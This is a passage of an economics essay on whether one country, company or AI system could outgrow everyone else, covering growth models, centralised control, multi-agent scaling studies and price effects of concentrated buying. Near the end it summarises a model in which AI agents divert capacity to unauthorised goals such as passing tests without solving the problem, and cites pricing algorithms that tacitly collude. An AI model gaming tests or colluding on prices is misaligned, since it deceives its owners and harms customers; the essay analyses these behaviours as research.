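In this model, a single winner is most likely to emerge in a worldwide market where anyone can buy from anyone. We can't conclude much from it about computing power, though, because the total amount of resources in the model is fixed, while the supply of chips is growing quickly.

### A growth rate that stays higher

When the total grows, it is convenient to describe the leader's share s by its odds, s/(1 − s), meaning the leader's holdings divided by everyone else's. A share of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. If the leader grows at a rate g and everyone else at a rate h, both compounding continuously, the odds after t years are

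s(t)/(1 − s(t)) = [s(0)/(1 − s(0))] × e^((g − h)t).

The speed at which shares shift depends only on the gap between the growth rates. A leader growing at 30% while the rest grow at 20% gains share as fast as one growing at 10% while the rest don't grow at all. If the rates are equal, the shares don't change. The time a leader needs to reach half of the total is as follows.

| Starting share | Gap of 1 point | Gap of 10 points | Gap of 100 points |
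|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 years | 46 years | 4.6 years |
| 10% | 220 years | 22 years | 2.2 years |
| 25% | 110 years | 11 years | 1.1 years |

A large head start shortens the time to dominance by less than its size suggests. An agent with 25% of resources has 25 times the share of an agent with 1%, but with the same advantage in growth rate, it still needs about a quarter as long to reach 50%. If that advantage stays constant, an agent that takes 46 years to grow from 1% to 50% needs another 46 to reach 99%.

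An investor's wealth grows at a rate equal to its return times the fraction of that return it reinvests. If one investor earns 20% a year and reinvests nine tenths of it, its wealth grows 18% a year. If another earns 16% and reinvests half, its wealth grows 8%. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn higher returns and reinvest more of them. The rich have tended to save more, and some of the best investments come with fixed costs or are open only to large private investors. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones.

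In the past, by their account, such leads partly corrected themselves. Capital needed workers, so accumulating more of it lowered the return, just as a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. If machines could do all the work, extra capital would stay useful and its return would no longer fall in this way. Almost everything would eventually belong to those who started richest, saved most and invested for long-run growth.

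The last condition, like the yard-sale model, involves the logarithm of wealth. The Kelly rule tells an investor to maximise the expected value of that logarithm. Trammell and Patel write that if everyone saves equally and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the rule will almost certainly own nearly everything in the very long run. A Kelly investor would refuse the yard-sale bet, since any stake on a fair coin lowers the expected logarithm of its wealth. Agents in the yard-sale model can't refuse, because the bets represent pricing mistakes that come with any trading.

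A gap of 100 points is less implausible in an economy where machines build machines than it is today. Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, but faster growth for everyone doesn't by itself create a gap between agents. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz also lists political conditions that Trammell and Patel's argument needs: people stay in control of their investments, governments redistribute little, and private property is respected at any scale, up to whole galaxies.

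The more ordinary weakness is that gaps close. The forecaster's final share depends on the gap added up over time, so how long the gap lasts can matter as much as how large it is. Suppose the forecaster starts with 10% and a 100-point gap, but rivals learn from it and the gap halves every year. Its odds then grow by a factor of only e^1.44, or about 4.2, and its share levels off at 32%. If the gap takes two years to halve, the share levels off at 67%.

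### Growth that speeds up with size

The gap need not close if being bigger makes an agent grow faster. Tom Davidson examines this possibility for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.) His examples use hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t).

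In the formula, a country's growth rate is always a constant k times its current output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The formula gives infinite output at the singular point, t = 1/(kY₀), where Y₀ is the country's starting output. A country that starts with more output reaches this point earlier. No real economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula must fail before then.

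If two economies start at 60 and 40, the leader produces 60/(1 − 0.9) = 600 when nine tenths of its time to the singular point has passed. The follower has then covered only six tenths of its own, longer time, so it produces 40/(1 − 0.6) = 100. The shares are now about 86% and 14%. The table also shows a much smaller lead.

| Leader's time elapsed | Growth in leader's output | Leader's share, starting at 60% | Leader's share, starting at 51% |
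|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2-fold | 67% | 52% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 86% | 58% |
| 99% | 100-fold | 98% | 84% |
| 99.9% | 1,000-fold | 99.8% | 98% |

Most of the divergence comes at the end. If the larger economy begins with growth of 3% a year, its singular point is 33 years and four months away. Its share is 67% in year 17, 86% in year 30 and 98% in year 33. An observer in year 17 might reasonably conclude that little was changing.

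The last column qualifies the claim that a small lead is enough. A country that starts with 51% does eventually reach 98%, but only after expanding a thousandfold, while one that starts with 60% gets there after expanding a hundredfold. If energy, land or materials stop growth after a tenfold expansion, the country that started with 51% has only 58%.

Davidson expects growth to accelerate because artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here includes robots able to do physical work, would let a country turn output into more labour, which would then produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

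*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. Research in each field improves research in the others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

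Trammell and Korinek, however, find that automating research may not transform growth unless production is automated too. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) surveys these models and concludes that their growth paths are extremely sensitive to their assumptions. Some plausible assumptions produce a six-year singularity, but this sensitivity makes the result much too uncertain to plan around.

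### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Even if growth does accelerate, the size that matters for countries that trade is that of their whole trading bloc. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading and the other 75% carried on together, the bloc would grow faster under the formula. By the time the bloc was nine tenths of the way to its singular point, the American share would be below 5%.

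A country needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would give the United States a 73% share.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

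The White House has also compared AI to the industrial revolution. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, describes how industrialising nations pulled ahead of the rest and says the administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. The chapter states a goal for one technology, which is far from a plan to outgrow everyone else.

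A country that produced half of world output would still not be self-sufficient. Making chips requires machines and materials from many countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking equipment. Davidson argues that the leader could withstand the loss of trade. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep its majority, and it could recover quickly in an economy that doubles every year or faster. It might not have to cut off trade at all, since the ability to do so would give it leverage in trade negotiations. It could also cut its ties gradually, so that its output never fell.

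This answer assumes that everyone suffers equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the others' fell only from 40 to 20, the lead would disappear. Which side would suffer more depends on who makes the parts that are hardest to replace, and a country can lead in AI without making most of them. Gradual separation avoids the problem but gives the others time to prepare.

### Copying as a brake

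Davidson finds technology diffusion the most troubling objection, because those behind can copy a leader's methods more cheaply than they could invent them. Diffusion helped Japan and China grow much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century. In AI, he points to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training techniques. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model had made such systems easier to reproduce, even though it revealed little more than a graph.

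Anyone who buys access to an AI model can train another model on its answers, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to copy it. If the United States held the lead, its companies would be competing fiercely for these sales, so a government that wanted to prevent copying would have to forbid many of them and accept lower output at home.

Davidson also thinks much of the new production would take place abroad. Advanced AI would give the United States a great deal of cheap cognitive labour. This labour is most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are in other countries. American AI systems might direct German workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then build the next generation in Germany too. A single American AI company might keep most of the profit by charging monopoly prices, but if several AI companies competed,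 German firms might keep most of it.

The signs so far are consistent with quick diffusion. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said Chinese AI was just months behind American AI, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). In July, Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) reported that the gap between OpenAI and its competitors had narrowed considerably.

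However, being months behind matters more when growth is faster. Suppose two countries are identical except that one reaches each level of output a fixed time after the other.

| Growth of both countries | Follower's delay | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 5 years | 54% |
| Doubling every year | 6 months | 59% |
| Doubling every year | 5 years | 97% |
| Doubling every month | 6 months | 98% |

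Whether the delay in copying the leader's products would shrink as growth speeds up depends mainly on who does the copying. Human engineers may need months to take a product apart and work out how it was made, however quickly the leader is advancing, and by then the product could be obsolete. A follower with capable AI systems of its own could use them to speed up copying, much as the leader's systems speed up invention.

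Daniel Kokotajlo is more confident that a lead would hold. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from historical cases that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI advanced gradually. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains why the industrial revolution might be a poor guide. Spies and imitators then had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas a single corporation could hoard its ideas for the few months or years that matter. But the review also notes that a project forgoes income if it doesn't sell its innovations, and that competitors that do sell theirs may overtake it.

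Trammell and Patel give another reason to doubt that catch-up growth will limit the leader's share. Poor countries have been able to catch up because imported machines made their many workers more productive. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and a country's income depends on how much capital it already has. Copying the leader's methods would then let others grow as fast as the leader, but no faster. In the share equation, the gap in growth rates would fall to zero and the shares would stop changing.

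Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to block diffusion. He doubts that the United States would do this to fellow democracies, since it would make Americans poorer and offend many of their values. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their existing controls on chip exports in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try. Davidson says he is less certain about diffusion than about any other part of the argument. That seems right, because fast copying would make pulling ahead impossible, while the other objections mostly describe obstacles that would make it harder.

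### The next majority, and the sun

Members of a winning bloc might also fear each other. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Fifty-one of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If this continued, only two people would be left after seven rounds. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

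He doesn't think the fear would be decisive. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and if the winner is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away. Ideology seems less likely to hold together an alliance whose members joined mainly for profit, and the point about governments depends on one controller being able to hold together everything it acquires.

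When the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing, followers can catch up, so a 90% share of output could prove temporary. Davidson suggests that the leader might prevent this by taking resources that nobody yet owns, such as energy in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If each country claimed energy in space in proportion to its output, a country with 90% of output would get 90% of the energy, and others could no longer catch up by learning its methods. Its share would rise further only if the race for space favoured whoever arrived first, and Davidson leaves open whether it would.

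### One company with a trillion dollars

A company would start with a much smaller share of the world economy than a country, but it would be easier to coordinate. It could refuse any sale that helped its rivals, so diffusion would be less of a problem. Davidson thinks it unlikely that one company could outgrow the world, though more plausible than it sounds.

In his scenario, the company first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, perhaps by automating AI research first and then buying most of the world's computing power. It would then control nearly all of the world's high-quality thinking, human or machine. To produce more than half of the world's output, it would also need more than half of the physical capital, such as factories, machines and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital.

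No company could buy that much, so it would have to build capital that builds more capital. Davidson generously supposes that it acquires $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the capital doubles every month, it grows to

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion,

which is more than everyone else has. For comparison, the largest stock market flotation in history, by SpaceX in June 2026, raised about $75 billion according to Funcas. The company would need the proceeds of more than thirteen of these just to begin.

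The outcome depends mainly on the doubling time. Davidson estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months and would take more than eight and a half years to reach $400 trillion. The calculation also assumes that everyone else's capital doesn't grow. If theirs doubled once a year, it would reach $673 trillion after nine months, and the company would still have less. But the company would overtake them during the tenth month, so this assumption matters far less than the doubling time.

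In a later note, Davidson revised an assumption in a way that makes the scenario seem more likely. He had assumed the company would have AGI-level AI, but now thinks the relevant level is what it would have just after a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software. Such systems might design machines that multiply much faster. The likelihood of an explosion is a matter of judgement. A separate Forethought analysis estimates a roughly 50% chance that improvements in software alone could sustain accelerating AI progress, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology alone and 80% for growth in chip production alone.

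The company's other problems would remain. Competition between AI developers has made a monopoly look less likely than it might have in 2025, and suppliers with scarce skills, such as ASML, could demand a large share of the gains for their help. The government would also have strong reasons to step in, since factories that can multiply every month could make weapons. The company would need to hold the government off for the whole nine months by lobbying, filing lawsuits and making officials dependent on its services.

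## Whether one controller can run what it acquires

A company that turned $1 trillion of capital into $512 trillion in nine months would have to run all of it, deciding every day which machines to repair, which orders to fill first and where to send scarce parts. There are two classic reasons to expect a single controller to do this badly, though AI could weaken both. The controller lacks knowledge that only the people on the spot have, and large organisations lose information and effort between their layers.

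### What the person on the spot knows

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against economists who believed a planning board could direct a whole economy. He granted that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but said it would lack "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples is a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. Statistics can't carry this knowledge to the centre, because compiling them means lumping together things that differ in location or quality. Some of it is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't easily put it into words.

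Central planning is difficult because conditions change. If they never did, a planner could draw up one good plan and keep to it. Hayek's alternative is the price system. When a source of tin runs out, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it. They need to know only the price, and hardly any of them know why it rose.

If each layer of management passes on 90% of what matters, the top of a five-layer organisation learns 59% of it. Doing without layers requires many more links as an organisation grows, since ten people who all talk to one another need 45 and a thousand need 499,500. Employees of a large firm also have less reason to work hard than those of a small one, because their careers depend less on how well the firm does and more on winning internal contests, and because slacking is harder to spot.

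Economists call costs that rise with size in this way diseconomies of scale. These costs have never set a fixed limit on how large an organisation can grow. *Whence Scale Diseconomies?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that organisational innovations have allowed firms and governments to grow larger over the centuries.

Diseconomies of scale can cap an agent's share just by removing its growth advantage. Suppose a company grows 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else while it is tiny, and loses one point of that advantage for every 4 points of share it gains. Its share then levels off at 40%.

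### Two cafés and a headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask what remains of Hayek's argument if AI can do all the cognitive work that humans do. Their model has two local managers, who could be running cafés, and a headquarters. Contracts can't foresee everything, so whoever owns a café decides what happens in the cases the contract leaves out. The model runs in three stages:

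1. The three parties agree on who will own the cafés.
2. Each makes an effort that no contract can specify. A manager might learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat.
3. They earn revenue and divide it according to what each contributes.

The three parties divide what they earn by the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the three could join the business. Because the managers can't form a business without headquarters, a manager deciding whether to work harder gives a weight of 1/3 to the extra value created with all three parties present, 1/6 to the extra value created with only headquarters, and 1/2 to the extra value created alone.

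Ownership changes the last two. Let v be what the manager's effort adds when working with headquarters and one café. A manager who owns the café could also earn αv alone, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures local autonomy. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them and raise v to λv, but the manager then has nothing to fall back on. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if

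λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns both, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive overall. Coordination has to raise the value of effort by more than 60% if a manager alone can achieve 20% of what is possible with headquarters, but any gain is enough if a manager alone can achieve nothing.

Now suppose that only the local manager knows what the customers like, and a café is worthless without this knowledge. Owning the second café no longer helps headquarters when it deals with the first manager, because it can't use that café without its manager. The coordination term drops out of the model but the manager's fallback remains, so the managers should own their cafés, which is Hayek's conclusion in the model's terms.

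AI can remove this limit by making tacit knowledge transferable. Sales records and recordings of skilled staff can be used to train a system that headquarters can copy at almost no cost. Headquarters can then acquire both the café and the knowledge needed to run it, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

Headquarters must still be able to process what it receives. With N similar cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition becomes

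λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, λ must exceed 12 if headquarters can handle 10 cafés, 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. But in their model, headquarters is a single party with no internal layers, however large it grows, and extra processing capacity costs it nothing. The model shows what a centre would gain by handling everything, but not whether a real centre could do so.

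### Cookies and supermarkets

The early evidence comes mostly from retailing. In the 1980s, software at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies set when each shop mixed dough, baked and handed out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores by satellite in 1987, and its central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest American retailers now have over 40% of their sector, up from less than 15% in the 1970s. Across the private sector, the share of the top four firms has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown, more in sales than in headcount.

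This evidence fits the predictions, but mergers and cheaper transport could also have raised concentration, and none of it involved AI that could do a manager's whole job. The concentration is also far below that of a single agent controlling a market. Four retailers with 10% each add only 0.04 to the Herfindahl index, which is 1 when one firm has the whole market. In a more direct test, Anthropic let a language model make the key decisions for a small online shop. The shop didn't make a profit, and some of the model's choices were very bad, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig can imagine a later version doing much better.

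### Where local control survives

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that favour local decisions. People may keep an advantage in rare cases with little data, or where a decision depends on reading a face. A rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth, although the space agency still owns it. Competition law, privacy rules and professional licences can keep decisions dispersed, and many people may want a human judge. They expect such cases to cover a shrinking part of the economy, although they allow that local decisions may do better in turbulent periods. That exception could be large, since an economy growing fast enough for one agent to outgrow the rest of the world would be very turbulent.

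In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI might instead move knowledge outwards from headquarters. He observes that much of a franchise's tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, is already at headquarters, while the local routines are in a manual. With capable AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. In the model, this would raise α. If the owner alone could achieve 80% of what is possible with headquarters, instead of 20%, the threshold for λ in the two-café case would rise from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge could flow outwards, but think central control would still prevail wherever the cafés depend heavily on one another.

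Goldfarb's evidence includes an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it, and a survey in which 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. Goldfarb also cites online platforms such as Shopify, which supply payments and analytics while thousands of sellers make their own decisions. These platforms are an awkward example because a company that supplies what all the sellers need may be able to shut any of them out.

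The disagreement is partly about who gets the AI. Goldfarb expects that everyone will be able to buy it as long as several developers compete. In that case, α rises along with λ and the outcome could go either way. A single agent that kept the best systems to itself would get the gains from coordination without giving anyone else the means to do without it.

### A company made of copies

The online essay *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* takes the opposite view to Hayek's. It argues that one conglomerate could end up owning everything worth owning, because AI agents can copy themselves and so "there is no size at which the agent corp becomes inefficient or sloppy".

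A gifted manager can pay attention to only a few divisions, but copying would let a gifted AI system work in all of them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), adds that AI systems might not compete with one another inside an organisation as employees do, and might exchange their internal states at terabytes a second, whereas people exchange about a word a second. If so, an organisation of AI systems could keep growing long after a human one would have stalled. Millidge's two advantages are guesses about future systems.

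Measurements of current systems are less encouraging. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six kinds of task, using nine models and four ways of organising a team. The table gives average success rates for the single agents and for the best kind of team.

| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
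| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news. The Minecraft task requires a few steps in a fixed order, so the teams spent much of their effort messaging each other. Using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and kinds of team.

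However, Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget, whereas a growing company adds computing power along with copies. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) comes closer to that case. Going from 10 agents to 20 generally raised the total output of competent models, but efficiency per agent fell from 95% to 30% for GPT-5-mini and from 45% to 18% for o3.

The closest test of copies in the strict sense is *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Up to eight agents running on the same model took turns in a three-round discussion, each reading everything written so far, and then the first one wrote the answer. On abstract algebra, one model scored 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. There were only 17 questions, each asked three times, so the drop from four copies to eight is four answers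 out of 51 and could be chance.

The amount of reading is more certain. Counting the reading for the final answer, two copies read 21 messages under these rules and eight copies read 300, so four times as many copies do about 14 times as much reading.

A better organised team can avoid much of this, because most copies don't need to read most messages. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) reported the same pattern of early gains followed by diminishing returns, and proposed a structured team to limit the overhead. Structure can't remove every limit, though. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) found that when agents receive their tasks in advance, the gains generally follow the classic laws of distributed computing, such as Amdahl's law. Under that law, if a tenth of a job has to happen in sequence, ten copies finish it about 5 times as fast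 as one, a hundred about 9 times, and no number more than 10 times.

So the essay's claim is wrong about present systems whose agents work together on one job. Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may coordinate better. A conglomerate could also avoid the problem by giving each factory its own copy of the AI and having the copies communicate rarely. But if the factories interact so little, λ is close to 1, and common ownership makes them hardly more productive than they would be under separate owners with the same AI. Such a conglomerate could still grow by reinvesting its profits but would have little advantage in running what it owns.

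### The same mistake everywhere

Copies also tend to share their errors. If three independent advisers are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. Three identical copies that make the same mistakes are still wrong 10% of the time. Real copies fall in between, because chance and different instructions make their answers vary. A coordinator that checks the work can catch some errors, but it would approve a mistake if it were prone to the same one. In the tests by Kim and colleagues, coordination failures multiplied through a team's work by an estimated factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately, and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their output. The share of tasks that failed differed much less between the two arrangements.

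In a market of ten firms, each firm makes a different bet on which technology will work, and if one is wrong, customers can still buy from the other nine. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) draws on research on organisations and science to argue that deep breakthroughs should come from groups of AI agents that think differently. A single controller could build such variety into its own agents, but it would have to tolerate many that disagree with its best judgement.

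### Running without outside prices

A controller that buys up its suppliers and rivals loses market prices as another check on its decisions. If the forecaster owns every chip factory and data centre, nobody else trades chips, so it has no market price to help it judge whether the next chip would do more good in a weather model or a drug laboratory. Hayek argued that even a single mind with all the facts would need something like prices, which are numbers that sum up how scarce each resource is given all its uses.

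An AI system could calculate such numbers, and copies with a shared goal would have no reason to exaggerate what they need. Getting the facts would be harder. Independent customers would still reveal what they will pay for a forecast, but as Hayek pointed out, the value of an input also depends on the conditions of its supply. In a market, rival chipmakers reveal those conditions when they undercut one another. A sole owner would have to run its own experiments or leave a few rivals in business to learn how cheaply a chip could be made.

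### More powerful than anybody, or than everybody

Millidge considers a world of many powerful AI systems more likely than a singleton, partly because intelligence seems to bring diminishing returns. In training, each further equal reduction in a model's error requires about twice the resources. The forecaster's quality, 10√x with x chips, also rises more slowly as chips are added. With 80 of 100 chips it would reach 89, while a rival with the other 20 would reach 45, so four times the chips would make the forecast only twice as good.

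Slow progress also limits the value of a short lead. If training a successor takes three to six months, a developer six months ahead has time for one or two rounds of training, and new chips and power supplies can take years. Millidge calls this evidence circumstantial. Future systems might learn without full retraining, and computing hardware improved exponentially for decades even though, as far as Millidge knows, the industry's workforce did not grow exponentially.

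Rivals can also combine their resources. An agent with 40% of resources may defeat any one of three rivals with 20% each, but together the rivals have 60%. In a December 2025 keynote, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge distinguished being "more powerful than anybody" from being "more powerful than everybody". Players of strategy games usually unite against whoever is ahead.

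Diminishing returns make such a coalition stronger. Suppose an agent's strength is the square root of its resources, and allies can add their strengths together. A leader with 70% has a strength of 8.4, while three allies with 10% each have a combined strength of 9.5. But the leader could divide its resources among seven copies with 10% each. Their combined strength would be 22.1 if they coordinated perfectly, and they would still beat the coalition if poor coordination cut that by half.

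## How concentration disturbs prices, wages and investment

An agent that keeps buying a scarce resource affects people who never deal with the agent, because they pay the same market price. The size of the effect depends on how easily buyers can do without the resource and how quickly producers can make more of it.

### One large buyer

Suppose a market supplies 100 units of computing power, and an agent that used to buy none now takes 20. The price must rise until the other buyers want only 80. The elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. If it is −0.5 at every price, the quantity is proportional to 1/√price. The price must then be multiplied by 1/0.8² = 1.5625, a rise of about 56%, to reduce the quantity to 80%. The other buyers end up spending 25% more money for 20% fewer units.

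In general, when the agent takes a share s, the price rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−1/ε), where ε is the elasticity without its minus sign.

| Share the agent takes | Price rise, elasticity −0.25 | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1 | Elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 20% | 144% | 56% | 25% | 12% |
| 50% | 1,500% | 300% | 100% | 41% |

If producers can increase supply, the price rises much less. When a 1% higher price increases supply by 1%, an agent that takes 20 units raises the price by only 14%, and other buyers get about 6% fewer units. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so at first the price rise is closer to the larger figure for fixed supply.

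The agent also pays the higher price on everything it buys, which gives it a reason to buy less. At 20 units the market price is 1.56 times the original, but each further unit costs the agent about 2.34 times the original, because buying it raises the price of the other 20. If five separate firms bought 4 units each, a further unit would cost the firm buying it 1.72 times the original, because that firm would pay the increase only on its own units. Five competing buyers would therefore push the price higher than one buyer with the same needs would.

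That restraint disappears if the agent already owns a large stock. A price rise then makes it richer, and it can borrow against the gain to buy more.

### The Hunt brothers' silver

A trader corners a market by controlling so much of the supply that anyone who needs the good has to buy it on the trader's terms. The best-known modern attempt is the silver corner of 1979–80. Nelson Bunker Hunt and William Herbert Hunt, heirs to a Texas oil fortune, had been buying silver since the early 1970s, largely because they expected inflation to reduce the value of paper money. In 1979 they and their Saudi partners bought far more, as metal and through futures contracts, which are agreements to buy on a set date at a set price.

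Most futures traders settle in cash before the delivery date, but the Hunts often insisted on receiving the silver. A seller who had promised silver without owning any then had to find some, in a market where the Hunts and their partners already held well over 100 million ounces in metal and contracts. The price rose from about $6 an ounce at the start of 1979 to nearly $50 in January 1980.

Futures made it easy to build on these gains. A buyer puts down only a deposit, called margin, and receives cash as the price rises, which can serve as the deposit on more contracts. When the price falls, the buyer must pay cash instead. A buyer holding contracts for 50 million ounces must pay $50 million at once for every $1 fall in the price per ounce.

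The exchanges changed their rules, and on 7 January 1980 COMEX, the main New York silver exchange, limited how many contracts one trader could hold. On 21 January it allowed only trades that closed existing contracts, so the only buyers left were people getting out of earlier promises to sell. High prices had also increased supply, as households sold cutlery and coins for melting, and high interest rates made the Hunt brothers' loans expensive. In late March they could not pay the more than $100 million their broker demanded, and on 27 March the price fell below $11. Their default threatened several brokerage firms, so a group of banks lent a Hunt company $1.1 billion to settle the debts. In 1988 a jury found that the brothers had conspired to manipulate the market.

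The corner explains only part of the rise in silver prices. Gold nearly quadrupled over the same period without anyone cornering it, as investors worried about inflation and the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. Silver rose roughly eightfold, and the difference gives a rough estimate of how much the Hunts added.

The Hunt case is also an imperfect guide to an AI agent that accumulates chips. The Hunts were vulnerable because they had borrowed to hold silver they did not use, and because silver futures traded on a few exchanges that could change their rules overnight. An agent that uses its chips and pays for them out of revenue faces no margin calls, and it buys from its suppliers directly rather than through an exchange.

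### Chips, power and credit since 2025

The AI industry as a whole has become a large buyer. Memory-chip makers moved production towards the fast memory that AI processors need, and ordinary memory for computers and phones became much more expensive from late 2025.

Electricity shows a similar pattern in some places. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 American states and Washington DC, pays power stations to guarantee that they will be available. The price was $29 per megawatt-day for the year from June 2024, $270 the next year and $329, the maximum allowed, the year after. Expected demand from data centres was a major reason for the rise, although power stations were also closing and PJM had changed how it counts their capacity. These payments are only part of a household's bill.

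Several AI companies have also borrowed heavily to build data centres. If they struggle to repay, their debts can cause trouble for lenders who never chose to bet on AI, as the Hunts' debts did for brokers and banks.

All of this involves several competing firms rather than a single agent. The five companies that own most AI computing power each negotiate for their own chips and electricity, and their rivalry may have raised prices more than one combined buyer would have. A combined buyer would still be more worrying, because it could decide who else gets any chips.

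### When one agent shops for many

An agent can also distort prices without owning much, if many people let it choose for them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider AI systems that shop for people and sometimes misjudge their preferences. In a large market, if the systems' errors are random and independent, they cancel out and prices still reflect what people want. But if a million households rely on one assistant that overrates a brand, the errors add up, and producers will make too much of that brand.

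Separate agents can also act like a single agent without a common controller. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing began in 2017. One proposed explanation is that the algorithms don't experiment enough to discover that undercutting a rival would be profitable.

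### How wages can restrain an AI agent

Prices can restrain agents as well. Pinter models firms that have already installed computing capacity A and left an AI agent in charge of it. The agent diverts an amount b to a task its owner did not authorise, such as passing a test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. It chooses b to maximise

m(X)Π(A − b) + f(b).

The firm earns profit Π(A − b) from the capacity left for useful work after the agent diverts b. The agent gets a score f(b) from the diverted capacity, and this score rises more slowly as b grows. X is total diversion across all firms. Diversion raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm at once, and m(X) is the fraction of profits that people expect to keep after allowing for that risk. The owner knows what the agent wants but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity.

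If every agent diverts half its capacity, output falls by 13% with the values in Pinter's main example. Firms want fewer workers at the old wage, but the number of workers is fixed, so the wage also falls by 13%, which is enough for everyone to have a job again. One more unit of useful capacity now adds 74% more profit than before, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. The scarcity of useful capacity would raise this extra profit by 59% even at the old wage, and cheaper labour accounts for the rest.

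This restraint depends on the agent caring about profit at all, and workers pay for part of it. Less diversion also doesn't guarantee higher wages. In another of Pinter's examples, AI takes over more tasks and labour's share of output falls from 65% to 55%. Useful work becomes more rewarding, so diversion drops from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity. Output rises by 5%, but wages fall by 11%.

### Why a good and a bad equilibrium can both exist

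Shared risk weakens the restraint because a disaster would destroy profits but not the agent's score. An agent that expects others to divert a lot therefore gives less weight to profit and diverts more itself. This feedback would disappear if the disaster reduced the score in the same proportion as profits.

In Pinter's main example, three levels of diversion are consistent with what agents expect of one another. The other columns follow from the model's equations.

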